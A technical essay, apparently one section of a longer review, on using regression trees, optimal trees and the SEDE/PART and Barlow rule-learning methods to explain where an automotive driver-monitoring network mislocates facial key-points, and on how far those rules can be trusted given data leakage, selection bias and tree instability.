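A tree's box-shaped regions fit a slanted boundary badly. Suppose a key-point fails whenever pitch plus yaw is above zero. On a chart of the two angles, each from -30 to +30 degrees, the boundary runs diagonally from corner to corner, and the tree can only approximate it with steps. With 8 leaves and even steps, the tree misclassifies one sixteenth of the chart. With 16 leaves, it misclassifies one thirty-second, so halving the misclassified area takes twice as many leaves.

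This reduces accuracy and can also mislead an engineer, who sees several rules with different thresholds on pitch and yaw and may mistake one problem for several. Anyone who suspects a particular combination, such as pitch plus yaw, can easily add a column for it to the table, and the tree can then find the boundary with a single cut. For failures caused by shadows, a more useful column might be the angle between the face and the light, which the simulator could calculate.

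Gradual changes cause a similar problem. If the error climbs steadily from 0.02 to 0.40 as the head nods, there is no natural threshold, but the tree will cut somewhere anyway. Trees with a linear formula in each leaf handle this better. *CLARITree* (2026) describes a fast way to grow them, with results close to the optimum on small and medium-sized data sets. However, their rules are harder to interpret, because each leaf contains a formula with up to three angles instead of a single number.

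### Variables that matter only together

The method is greedy, meaning it picks the best question at each step without looking ahead to later ones. This fails when two variables have an effect only in combination.

Suppose a point in the middle of the lower lip has an error of 0.30 when the head tilts (roll) and turns (yaw) towards the same side, and 0.02 when it tilts one way and turns the other. If all four combinations are equally common, the mean error is 0.16 for tilts to either side and for turns to either side. A cut at zero on either angle therefore removes none of the variation in error, although cutting on roll and then on yaw would explain all of it.

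Computer scientists call this pattern XOR (exclusive or). *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that the first greedy cut on such data is effectively random, so a tree with two levels of cuts almost always makes mistakes. If the first cut is forced to be in the middle, the same greedy method makes no mistakes. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) adds irrelevant variables to the data and proves that, under its conditions, the greedy method uses one of them for the first cut.

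*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) gives the first formal proof that greedy trees fail on XOR, but the result concerns data with many variables. For 3,854 samples, its formula implies that a greedy tree leaves at least half of the variance unexplained only if there are about 57 variables or more. With IEE's four variables, it implies nothing. A greedy tree can also recover from a bad first cut. If it happens to cut roll at 10 degrees, three quarters of the images below the cut (assuming an even spread) tilt to the same side. Among all images below the cut, the mean error is 0.23 for one direction of turn and 0.09 for the other, so a split on yaw now reduces the variance. The tree eventually finds the pattern, but with more leaves than necessary.

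There is still some reason to expect the pattern with faces, because a mirror image reverses both roll and yaw. If the network fails on a symmetrical face in symmetrical light when the face tilts and turns to the left, it should also fail when the face tilts and turns to the right. Uneven faces and light from one side break the symmetry, and the search doesn't sample all postures equally, so an exact balance is unlikely. But a partial balance could still push an important split far down the tree. Plotting the errors against pairs of angles is an easy way to check.

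### What optimal trees change

Optimal-tree algorithms choose all the questions together, looking for the tree with the smallest total loss, usually with a limit on depth and a penalty for each question. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. A formula in *RS-ORT* (Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua, 2025) gives an upper limit of about 900 billion possible trees for 3,854 images, four numeric variables and only two levels of questions.

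Algorithms that search for the optimal tree avoid trying every possible tree by calculating the lowest loss that a partial tree could still reach. If that is no lower than the loss of the best complete tree so far, they discard every tree that begins that way. Van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026) compared 18 ways to order this search in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*. Their program found three-level regression trees 40 times faster than Quant-BnB, an earlier method. With larger depth limits, almost all their searches ran out of time after 15 minutes. But the program starts with the greedy tree and keeps improving it, so an engineer can stop it at any point and have a tree at least as good as the greedy one on the data used to grow it.

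The improvement in accuracy is often small. Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues compared their trees with greedy ones on ten data sets, using two levels of questions. The error on new data was the same to two decimals on six of them. The largest improvement was about 9%, on data from the steel industry. The data set most like IEE's, with four variables from a power plant, improved by less than 1%. The search on that data set took 56 minutes on a large computer, while the greedy method took almost no time. The gains are a little more consistent for classification. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) reports 5% better test accuracy than greedy methods.

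*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes SPLIT, one compromise between the two approaches, which optimises the upper levels of the tree and uses greedy cuts near the leaves. This makes sense for XOR, since a wasted cut is most harmful at the top, where it affects every rule below.

An optimal tree still divides the data into boxes, so it can only approximate slanted boundaries in steps, and it learns from the same unevenly sampled images. The face model would also need to be converted, for instance into ten yes-or-no columns such as "Is this face 9?". For IEE, the most practical use may be to fit an optimal tree to the three angles alone, for one troublesome key-point on one face. Current algorithms can easily fit a three-level tree to the few hundred images involved, and with at most eight leaves, the tree can be read at a glance.

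## What the trees found, and how far their rules can be trusted

Ul Haq and colleagues grew their 27 trees from the 3,854 images of five MOSA+ runs. They measured the trees' accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the images into ten parts and compares the real errors in each part with the predictions of a tree grown on the other nine. The predictions differed from the real normalised errors by 0.01 on average. The researchers call the trees accurate because this difference is far below the 0.05 that IEE accepts, and they conclude that the four image characteristics "largely explain the variance" in the errors. The trees had 25.7 nodes on average, which is small enough to read.

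Some trees are less accurate than the average. In the thesis version of the study, Ul Haq plots the 27 results on an axis from 0.005 to 0.030, so the least accurate trees probably have errors two or three times the average. These may well be the trees for the mouth points and key-point 7, the points whose errors vary most.

### Key-point 26 on face 9

The published examples come from the tree for key-point 26, the mouth point with the largest errors in the search. All four rules concern face model 9.

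| Pitch | Roll | Yaw | Mean normalised error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 18.41 | any | any | 0.04 |
| 18.41 or more | below -22.31 | below 17.06 | 0.26 |
| 18.41 or more | below -22.31 | 17.06 to 19 | 0.71 |
| 18.41 or more | below -22.31 | 19 or more | 0.36 |

The network places the point fairly well on average when this face is level, raised or only moderately lowered. When the head is far down and tilted strongly to one side, the mean error is at least five times the threshold for a severe misprediction. This mean error peaks in a band of yaw less than two degrees wide.

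In one example image that satisfies the first rule, the error is 0.013, or under 3 pixels on a face 200 pixels high. In another that satisfies the third rule, with the head further down and to the right, the error is 0.89, or 178 pixels, so the distance from the predicted mouth point to the mouth is almost the height of the face.

The table leaves out the images with pitch of at least 18.41 and roll of at least -22.31, which are in the full tree that Ul Haq and colleagues published online. Without them, a reader can't tell how much of the network's worse performance comes from roll and how much from pitch. The table does show that posture matters a great deal for face 9, but not whether the network does worse on face 9 than on the other nine faces.

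The means might also reflect how often the network fails rather than how badly. A network that picks the highest peak on a heatmap tends to be either nearly right or very wrong. If every failure on face 9 had an error of about 0.89, like the example, and every other image had an error of 0.02, means of 0.26, 0.71 and 0.36 would correspond to failure in 28%, 79% and 39% of images. Under the same assumption, the first rule's mean of 0.04, which looks reassuring, would correspond to one failure in every 43 images. A histogram of the errors in each leaf would show whether the errors split this way.

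### A cause that the tree could not contain

The image with the error of 0.89 has a shadow on the face. Ul Haq and colleagues rendered it again with the same face and posture but moved the light source, so that only the direction of the shadow changed. They concluded that the shadow was the root cause of the large error, but they don't report the error for the new image.

This is the strongest causal evidence in the study because only one thing changes at a time. The two example images differ in posture, which affects the shadow, the perspective and the visible part of the mouth at once.

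The tree has no variable for the light. While the light source is fixed, the posture and shape of the head determine where the shadow falls, so the angles and the face number can indirectly represent the shadow. The thresholds therefore depend on where the light was. If an engineer moved it ten degrees to one side, the range of yaw in which the network fails would probably move too, perhaps by a similar amount. In a real car, the light changes direction at every bend, so a rule about yaw between 17.06 and 19 degrees would mean very little.

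The test covered a single image from a leaf that holds at least 40. Repeating it on 40 images would take about four minutes of rendering and would show how many of the large errors disappear. A more thorough approach would let the search vary the direction of the light and record it in one or two more columns of the table, so that the tree could split on it directly. The same number of images would then have to cover a larger space, and the rules would be longer.

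Even so, the rule was useful because it led engineers to the right pictures. Ul Haq and colleagues say that such findings helped IEE direct its resources at the whole gaze detection system instead of only at the network.

### What "face 9" stands for

A rule that begins "if the face model is 9" may reflect the face's brown skin, its breadth, its aquiline nose, its uneven mouth, or several of these together. The data don't show whether the network does worse on brown skin. If it did, that would be a serious finding about a safety system.

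Several explanations fit the results of the shadow test. A prominent nose may cast a longer shadow across the mouth. Shadow may hide more detail on darker skin because the picture already has less contrast there. An uneven mouth may be hard to locate when part of it is in shadow.

Replacing the face number with columns for skin colour, face width, nose and mouth would make the rules seem more informative without adding information. Even if each trait had only two values, there would be 16 combinations, more than the study's ten faces could cover. If face 9 were the only one with both brown skin and an uneven mouth, a cut on either trait might in effect be a cut on face 9.

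Separating the traits requires new faces. The easiest experiment would keep the mesh of face 9, change only the skin texture, and render both versions in the postures of the bad leaves. The marked nodes would stay in place, so nobody would have to mark the key-points again. Someone should still check that the new texture lines up with the mesh, because IEE has had trouble with this before. Changing the nose or mouth alters the mesh and takes more work. Four altered faces, each with one trait changed, would show the effect of each trait on its own. Finding out whether skin colour matters only in combination with a certain nose would take up to 16 faces.

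### What an average error of 0.01 is worth

The comparison with 0.05 is not a good test of the trees, because IEE's threshold limits how far the *network* may misplace a point. It is not a standard for how closely a tree should predict that distance.

A better comparison is with a forecast that ignores the image characteristics. If a key-point's errors were spread evenly between 0 and 0.04, predicting 0.02 for every image would give a mean absolute error of 0.01. If a tree for this point also scored 0.01, using the image characteristics would not have made its predictions any more accurate.

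Rare failures make the measure even less informative. Suppose that 40 of the 3,854 images have an error of 0.71 and the rest have an error of 0.02. Predicting the overall mean (0.027) every time gives a mean absolute error of 0.014. Predicting 0.02 every time misses every failure, yet its mean absolute error is 0.007, which is lower than the published average for the trees.

Neither the paper nor the thesis reports the error of a constant prediction, although the software could have calculated it. Weka's *Evaluation*, which scores models, has a function for the mean absolute error of the "prior", which for a numeric target is a constant prediction based on the training data. OpenML defines a standard measure, *relative_absolute_error*, that divides the model's mean absolute error by that of the constant prediction, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the constant.

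The claim about explained variance also needs a number, usually

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_t$ is the real error in image $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the tree's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the mean. In the example with 40 failures, a constant forecast scores zero or less, and a tree that isolates the failures scores 1. Squaring gives the large errors most of the weight, so $R^2$ suits this purpose better than the mean absolute error.

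Some indirect evidence suggests that the trees predict better than a constant. The average tree kept about 26 nodes after pruning on held-out images, and the rules for key-point 26 differ from each other far too much for a constant to do equally well. So the claim that the trees explain much of the variance is plausible, at least for the points that fail badly. For a point that rarely fails, the tree may explain almost none of it and still have a very low mean absolute error.

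Two other figures would be more useful for IEE's purposes than either measure: the share of severe mispredictions that fall in leaves marked as severe, and the share of images in those leaves that are severely mispredicted.

### Relatives on both sides of the test

Cross-validation gives a fair estimate for new data only if the test images are independent of the training images, and here nearly all the images are related. Each of the five runs starts with 27 random combinations, 135 in total, and the search bred the other 3,700 or so images from earlier ones. If Weka assigns the images to ten folds at random, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of a bred image's two parents is among the training images when that image is tested. Crossover, especially in MOSA+, often produces children that are close to their parents.

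*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives an example of what can go wrong. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A program that tries to diagnose the disease from walking speed is right about half the time when tested on a person it has never seen. When ten recordings of each person are spread across the folds, it is right every time, because it identifies the person by their speed and returns the diagnosis already recorded for that person.

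The same thing happens with pictures of drivers. *Keep Your AI-es on the Road* (2020) trained a network to detect distracted drivers and first split about 22,500 video frames at random. The results "seemed too good" because frames of the same 26 drivers were on both sides of the split, so the paper held out all the frames of five drivers instead. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), engineers in the car industry describe making the same mistake. One recalls pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random.

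The size of the effect varies. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites work on geographical data in which random splits overstated performance by up to 80% in relative mean absolute error. In *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026), scores fell by 15 to 37 percentage points when all the examples from a document were kept in the same fold. Tree-based models lost the most because they could memorise patterns specific to one document. IEE's trees should be less affected. A leaf with 40 or more images cannot memorise a single picture, so a tree can exploit only large families of similar images, although an evolutionary search tends to produce such families.

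Near-duplicates are usually handled by keeping each source and everything derived from it on the same side of the split, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends. For IEE, this means splitting by search run: grow a tree on four runs, test it on the fifth, and repeat for each run. This requires no new images, but the trees learn from 80% of the data instead of 90%, and there are only five independent test sets, so the estimate is rough. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) explains that the precision of a grouped test depends on the number of independent recordings, not on the number of segments cut from them.

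Ul Haq and colleagues may already have had a better test set. They ran MOSA+ 20 times to compare the algorithms, and they say the data for the trees came from "five random runs". If these were five of the 20, the other 15 contain roughly 11,500 images that were not used for any tree.

*Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of small drones, points out that random folds can legitimately test, for example, how well a model fills gaps within recordings it has already seen. The published 0.01 is a reasonable measure of how well the tree predicts the error on another image from these same five searches. An engineer is more likely to ask about images from a new search, or about postures chosen without any search. Splitting by run tests the tree on a new search, but testing it on postures chosen without a search requires random images.

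### A sliver of the space with 130 times its share of images

The leaf with the mean of 0.71 is tiny. It includes one face out of ten, pitch from 18.41 to 30, roll from -30 to -22.31, and yaw from 17.06 to 19. Each angle has a range of 60 degrees, so the leaf's share of the whole space is

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{11.59}{60} \times \frac{7.69}{60} \times \frac{1.94}{60} \approx 0.00008$$

or 0.008%. If the 3,854 images were spread evenly, the expected number in this leaf would be 0.3. But a cut on yaw has only two sides, and REPTree accepts it only if both have at least 40 images. The search therefore sampled this corner at least 40 / 0.31, or about 130, times more densely than uniform sampling would. The real figure is probably closer to 200, because the minimum applies to the two thirds of the data that REPTree uses to grow the tree.

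It's not obvious why the search spent so long there, since MOSA+ stops pursuing a key-point once its error exceeds 0.05, and key-point 26 exceeds that easily. Most likely, another key-point's error was hard to push past 0.05 and came closest in this posture, so the search kept generating similar images.

Uneven sampling can distort averages over the search data even if every leaf mean is correct. The three leaves with roll below -22.31 cover 78%, 3% and 18% of the yaw range. Weighted by these shares, their mean error is about 0.29. If each leaf held the same number of images, the mean over the images would be 0.44. Averaging over the search data will therefore overstate the error in this region, and may overstate the network's error in general for the same reason.

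The mean within a leaf has the same weakness. If the images cluster around a few parents, as they may, the mean of 0.71 describes the area near those parents and not the whole box. The width of the band may also be an artefact. A family of near-identical images with a yaw of about 18 degrees and very large errors would produce a narrow leaf, whether or not the network recovers at 16 or 20 degrees. A shadow edge passing over the mouth could also produce a narrow band, and the published rules are consistent with both explanations.

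A simulator makes it cheap to find out. An engineer can hold face 9 at a pitch of 24 and a roll of -26, render it at every degree of yaw from 10 to 26, and look at the 17 errors in under two minutes. To correct the leaf mean, the engineer can draw 100 new combinations uniformly within the leaf's limits, which takes ten minutes. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the new mean will usually be within 0.06 of the true one. The same images also give the share of severe mispredictions. (Images in which the head hides the point don't count, so a few extra may be necessary.)

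Checking all 27 trees this way would take longer, about 30 hours with roughly 17 leaves per tree and 40 new images per leaf. But each image falls in one leaf of every tree, so a single random sample of the whole space could be used to check all the large leaves together, and only the small ones would need targeted sampling. The study's random-search baseline would have been a good start. If each of its 20 runs rendered as many images as a MOSA+ run, they produced about 15,000 random images. Around 1,240 of these would satisfy the first rule in the table and 38 would fall in the three bad leaves combined, but only about one would fall in the leaf with the mean of 0.71.

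### Why the worst leaf looks worse than it is

Another reason the 0.71 would probably be lower on fresh images is that a tree-growing program picks out groups with unusual means, and some groups are unusual partly by chance.

*Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) gives the example of a program that separates two groups only if the difference between their means exceeds some limit. The observed difference is correct on average over all samples, but too large on average over the samples in which the program decides to split, because a chance exaggeration makes a split more likely. In a full tree, values that are extreme by chance tend to end up in a leaf with other extreme values, so the leaf's mean is more extreme than it would be in new data.

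A small calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that 1,000 images all come from the same distribution of errors, with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and someone deals them at random into 25 groups of 40. The worst group will have a mean of about 0.45 on average, although nothing distinguishes it from the others. (REPTree's backfitting would reduce such an exaggeration by about a third, because the pruning images played no part in choosing the thresholds.)

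If the 40 images are independent, the difference between 0.71 and the neighbouring 0.36 is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than seven times the standard error of the mean. But if the images belong to about five families, with nearly the same error within each family, the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.13 and the difference is only 2.6 standard errors. A program that tries hundreds of cuts can find a difference like that by luck. The number of families in the leaf therefore matters more than the number of images, and IEE could count the families from the search logs.

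Athey and Imbens propose "honest" trees, which use one part of the data to choose the questions and another to compute the leaf means. They developed the method for experiments, to find groups of people who respond differently to a treatment, but it also works for ordinary regression trees. They also change the splitting criterion to account for how noisy the second set of means will be in small leaves. In their simulations, 90% confidence intervals from honest trees contained the true value about 90% of the time, while the figure for conventional trees was well below 90%.

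Honest estimation leaves fewer images for growing the tree. If half the images are used for growing and half for estimating, a failure region needs about 80 images to have 40 for the growing stage, before REPTree sets any aside for pruning. Athey and Imbens found that honest trees with 500 observations for each stage generally predicted less accurately than conventional trees with all 1,000. IEE would also have to divide the data by run, for example three runs for growing and two for the means, or related images would again end up in both sets. The honest means would still describe the postures that the search concentrates on. Drawing new random images inside each leaf is a form of honest estimation that avoids this problem. It takes more computing time, but all the original images can be used to grow the tree.

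### Correcting the interval instead of splitting the data

When new data are expensive, a company might prefer to use every image for both purposes and correct for the reuse afterwards. *Tree-Values* (Neufeld, Gao and Witten, 2021) presents a way to do this, called selective inference.

Suppose a leaf has a mean of 0.71. Roughly, the method works out whether the leaf would still appear if every error in it were shifted by the same amount, all other errors stayed the same, and the tree were grown again. It computes the exact set of leaf means for which the leaf survives, without regrowing the tree for each one. It then judges the observed mean only against data sets that would have produced this leaf. If the leaf would vanish as soon as its mean dropped to 0.70, an observed mean of 0.71 is weak evidence, because nobody would have looked at the leaf if its mean had been lower, so the confidence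 interval becomes very wide.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 200 observations, ten variables and trees of up to three levels. An ordinary 95% interval for a group's mean, which ignores how the group was formed, contained the true mean only 64.5% of the time at the second level and 71.1% at the third. For the difference between two neighbouring groups at the second level, coverage was 41%. The corrected intervals reached 95% coverage throughout, but they could be extremely wide, particularly deep in the tree and when the real differences were small. Honest splitting found fewer of the true divisions in the same simulations because it grows the tree from half the data.

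One of their examples bears directly on thresholds such as 18.41. In a study of lunch portions, the tree first split the participants at a hunger score of 1.8. A common test for trends gave this split a p-value below 0.001, but the corrected test gave 0.44. Hungrier people did tend to eat more, but there was little evidence that the groups on either side of 1.8 differed. The same could be true of a key-point whose error rises gradually with pitch.

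The method doesn't fit IEE's data very well. Its guarantees are derived assuming that the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable everywhere. IEE's normalised errors cannot be negative, and most are tiny while a few are enormous. They also vary much more in the bad leaves, and related images have related errors. Neufeld and colleagues report that their tests still work approximately when the errors aren't normal, but they leave open the harder problem of dependence between observations. Their procedure is also designed for CART, which uses two-way splits and a different kind of pruning, so IEE would have to give up REPTree. Rendering new images seems simpler, since each takes six seconds.

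### How a few images can change the whole tree

The rules can be unreliable even when the leaf means are correct. Neufeld and colleagues describe CART trees as highly unstable. REPTree shares the cause of that instability, because it also chooses a single best split at each node and builds everything below on that choice.

Removing one image can change a tree's rules, as an invented set of 300 images of one face shows. The best cut on pitch separates 100 images with a mean error of 0.300 from 200 with a mean of 0.050, which reduces the sum of squares by 4.17. The best cut on roll separates 120 images with a mean of 0.277 from 180 with a mean of 0.037, which reduces it by 4.15, so the tree splits on pitch first. Suppose one image with an error of 0.89 is then deleted, and that it was on the high-error side of the pitch cut but the low-error side of the roll cut. The reductions become 3.94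 for pitch and 4.31 for roll, so the tree splits on roll first, and every later split applies to different groups. An engineer would see a new set of rules and might wrongly conclude that the network had changed.

Such near-ties between cuts are likely when the real cause is missing from the table. If a shadow depends on pitch, roll and yaw together, each angle is a partial substitute for it, and several cuts may be almost equally good. The two trees may still predict similar errors for most images, so instability matters less to someone who wants predictions than to someone who wants to read the thresholds.

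Resampling shows how serious the instability is. For IEE, the simplest method is to grow the tree five times, leaving out a different run each time. If the leaf with the mean of 0.71 disappears when one run is left out, it probably came from a single family of images. With all 20 MOSA+ runs, an engineer could grow a hundred trees, each from runs drawn at random with replacement, and record the thresholds and the predictions for a fixed grid of postures. A pitch threshold that stays between 17 and 20 in nearly every tree deserves more trust than one that ranges from 5 to 25. Growing the trees takes little time and requires no new images. The resampling has to use whole runs, because resampling single images would leave most of each family in place and make the tree look more stable than it is.

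Resampling is less suitable for putting error bars on the leaf means. Neufeld and colleagues tested an existing method that calibrates the intervals by resampling. On data where every true mean was zero, its 90% intervals contained the true mean only 54% to 75% of the time. A resampled data set shares most of its observations with the original, so a group that looks bad by chance in one usually looks bad in the other too.

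An engineer also can't read a hundred trees at a glance. One way to keep the result readable is to publish the original tree and label each leaf with the share of resampled trees that predict a severe error for most of the postures in that leaf.

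## Finding rules for real photographs

A regression tree needs a table of the conditions behind each image, which real photographs don't have. Someone can mark the key-points by hand to measure the network's error, but nobody recorded the pitch of the head or the direction of the light. An engineer can recreate the failures in a simulator, describe the photographs with features from another network, or use software to estimate the missing conditions.

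### Recreating the failures in a simulator

The Luxembourg group and IEE used a simulator in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*. Their method, SEDE, starts from photographs on which a network fails, searches for rendered images that make it fail in a similar way, and learns rules from the simulator settings used to render them.

SEDE was tested on three IEE networks. One locates the 27 key-points, and the other two sort head postures into nine classes, such as "turned left" or "looking up". These two differ in the simulator that produced their training images. The simpler simulator has 13 settings and takes 20 seconds per image, while the more detailed one has 23 settings and takes 100 seconds. All three networks learned first from rendered images and then from a mixture that included photographs. The search can move the lamp in both simulators, so SEDE's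 rules can include lighting conditions, which the trees of Ul Haq and colleagues could not.

SEDE first groups the failing photographs with HUDD, a method from Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. The idea is that when a network fails on two photographs for the same reason, the same neurons should matter for both outputs. HUDD measures this by working backwards from the output. For a key-point network, it starts from the key-point with the largest error. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

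$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_j z_{jk}}\, R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in one layer and $z_{ik}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ in the layer below. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. The result is a relevance map for each layer, with one number per neuron. (These maps are different from the heatmaps that a key-point network outputs.)

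The distance between two photographs is the Euclidean distance between their relevance maps. HUDD starts with every photograph in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. It uses the number of clusters beyond which dividing them further barely makes them tighter. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. The photographs on which the three networks failed formed 31 clusters.

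Fahmy and colleagues used rendered images to check whether such clusters correspond to causes. They counted a cluster as explained if some setting varied at least 50% less in it than among all failing images, and if the cluster's mean lay near a value they had listed beforehand as risky, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. By this test, they explained 13 of 15 clusters for a gaze network, 8 of 14 for a network that detects closed eyes, and 15 of 17 for a head-posture network. In both unexplained head-posture clusters, the faces showed white teeth, which the training images lacked. The researchers left out the key-point network because they could not list its risky values in advance, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of network that IEE uses to locate facial points.

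Relevance maps may not be the best basis for clustering. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 ways of clustering failures whose causes the researchers had planted. The best one used features from a general-purpose pretrained network. On average, 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared a cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. This method also works when a company has bought a network and can't look inside it. SEDE would need a new measure of distance to use these clusters, and Attaoui and colleagues leave that combination to future work.

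### Searching for failures and near misses

SEDE runs three searches for each cluster. The cluster's radius is the distance between the relevance maps of its most central and outermost photographs. A rendered image belongs to the cluster if its relevance map is within that radius of the central photograph's map.

- The opening search looks for 25 rendered images that belong to the cluster and differ from each other as much as possible. While some of the 25 are still outside the cluster, any better candidate replaces the one furthest out. Once all are inside, a newcomer replaces its nearest neighbour only if this makes the set more varied. Without this step, all the faces might happen to have blue eyes, and the rule would mention eye colour.
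- The next search looks for a failing image close to each of the 25 and inside the cluster.
- The last search looks for an image close to each failing one on which the network succeeds. This image may lie outside the cluster.

The resulting pairs show where failure begins, which MOSA's search for a test suite does not aim to do. But the three searches took about 80 hours on average with the simpler simulator and 400 with the detailed one, and they give the rule learner at most 50 images per cluster, described by 13 or 23 settings. That is very little data, even if the images are well chosen, and some thresholds will probably reflect chance.

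### How PART turns the images into a rule

SEDE passes the settings and outcomes of these images to PART, a program that learns an ordered list of rules. PART starts growing a classification tree, expanding the most uniform groups first, and stops once it has a subtree that pruning would not simplify. It turns the leaf that covers the most images into a rule and discards the rest of the tree. It then removes the images covered by the rule and repeats the process on the rest until no images are left.

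The SEDE paper gives this example, with angles in degrees:

| Line | Condition | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yaw above 50.34 | failure |
| 2 | yaw below 13.34 | success |
| 3 | roll above 60 and yaw above 30 | failure |
| 4 | roll 60 or less | success |
| 5 | anything else | failure |

Each line applies only to images that no earlier line covers. Line 1 covers heads that are turned too far, so line 4 doesn't mean that the network works for every head that isn't strongly tilted.

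To get a single condition, SEDE takes each line that predicts failure and adds the opposite of every line before it. The result is long, but it can be simplified by hand. After lines 1 and 2, only images with yaw between 13.34 and 50.34 remain. Line 3 predicts failure for those with roll above 60 and yaw above 30. Line 5 predicts failure for those with roll above 60 and yaw of 30 or less. Together they cover every remaining image with roll above 60, so the threshold of 30 has no effect. The network fails if

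$$\text{yaw} > 50.34 \quad \text{or} \quad (\text{yaw} \geq 13.34 \ \text{and} \ \text{roll} > 60).$$

An engineer who read the list line by line might have spent time wondering what happens at 30 degrees.

The passing images closely resemble the failing ones, and PART leaves out any setting that both groups share because it doesn't help tell them apart. If everyone in the cluster looks up, the list won't mention pitch, although looking up may be part of the problem. SEDE therefore adds the range that each unmentioned setting takes among the failing images. In the example, it adds "pitch above 10", meaning a raised head. The complete rule is that the network fails when the head is raised by more than 10 degrees and is either turned by more than 50.34 degrees, or turned by at least 13.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60.

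The added ranges deserve less trust than the thresholds from PART. They describe the failures in one cluster, and SEDE has not compared those failures with successes outside the range, so the network might do just as badly with the head lowered.

### Testing the rules on new images

For each of 26 rules, the researchers rendered 500 new images with random settings inside the rule's ranges and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random images from the whole space.

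| Network | Rules | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy on images that match a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head posture, simpler simulator | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head posture, detailed simulator | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Key-points | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

The drop was statistically significant for 25 rules. The exception was a key-point rule with an accuracy of 39.2%.

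This is a much better test than the cross-validation of the 27 regression trees, because the new images are random draws, not descendants of the images that produced the rule. But the comparison with the whole space is easy to pass, because any rule that requires a strongly turned head will probably produce more failures than random postures do, even if its exact thresholds are wrong. Rendering another 500 images just outside each threshold would show whether the thresholds are right.

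The key-point results are less impressive than the others. That network already fails on 57% of random rendered images, and the rules raise this to between 61% and 98%. Its clusters also seem loose. The images that SEDE generated for them were on average only 25% closer to the central photograph than random failing images were, compared with 81% and 55% for the two head-posture networks. Some key-point rules may therefore describe what the network finds hard in general, and not what went wrong in one particular group of photographs. (Success here depends on the average error over the key-points, so the rules also say nothing about which point failed.)

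Five of the 31 clusters produced no rule. For four of them, all with the simpler simulator, the search found no rendered image that belonged to the cluster, which the researchers blame on the simulator's limited settings. For the fifth, it found images that belonged but none on which the network failed. The photographs in that cluster may have shown jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. I would treat such clusters as useful findings, because they contain real failures that the simulator can't reproduce and that a search within it would therefore miss. Someone should look at those photographs directly.

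### Features from another network

When there is no simulator, the columns of the table can come from a second network. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method, Barlow. The second network is an image classifier trained adversarially, meaning on images altered slightly in whatever way would mislead it most. The features inside such networks tend to correspond to things people can see. Barlow runs each photograph through this classifier and records the values in the layer just before the final scores. The network under test can be a different one.

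For each class of object, Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the tested network fails, and fits a tree with at most three levels. To find out what a feature means, the engineer looks at the photographs where its value is highest, at maps of where the feature responds in each photograph, and at copies of the photographs altered to increase its value.

Singla and colleagues judge the leaves by two numbers. If leaf $l$ contains $n_l$ photographs and $e_l$ failures, out of $E$ failures in total, then its error rate is $ER_l = e_l / n_l$ and its error coverage is $EC_l = e_l / E$. Both figures would also be useful for IEE's trees. The average leaf error rate combines them for the whole tree:

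$$ALER = \sum_l ER_l \times EC_l$$

Pick a failure at random and look up the error rate of its leaf: ALER is the value you get on average.

One example uses photographs of purses from ImageNet, a large public collection. The tested network misclassified 30.9% of them. A tree with a single question split them on a feature that seems to respond to buckles. The leaf where the feature was weak had an error rate of 41.8% and held 64.1% of the failures. The class has 1,300 photographs, so this leaf had 257 failures among 615 purses, and the other had 144 among 685, an error rate of 21.0%. ALER is 0.418 × 0.641 + 0.210 × 0.359, or 0.343. This is only slightly above the overall error rate of 0.309, although the network fails about twice as often in one leaf as in the other.

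On the data used to grow a tree, another split can never lower ALER, and a tree with a separate leaf for every photograph would score a perfect 1. Part of the improvement that Singla and colleagues find between trees with one level and trees with three is therefore automatic. Computing ALER on held-out photographs would correct this. It is more telling that, when the photographs were grouped by true class, a single split was enough in 60% of the classes to produce a leaf with at least a fifth of the failures and an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class average.

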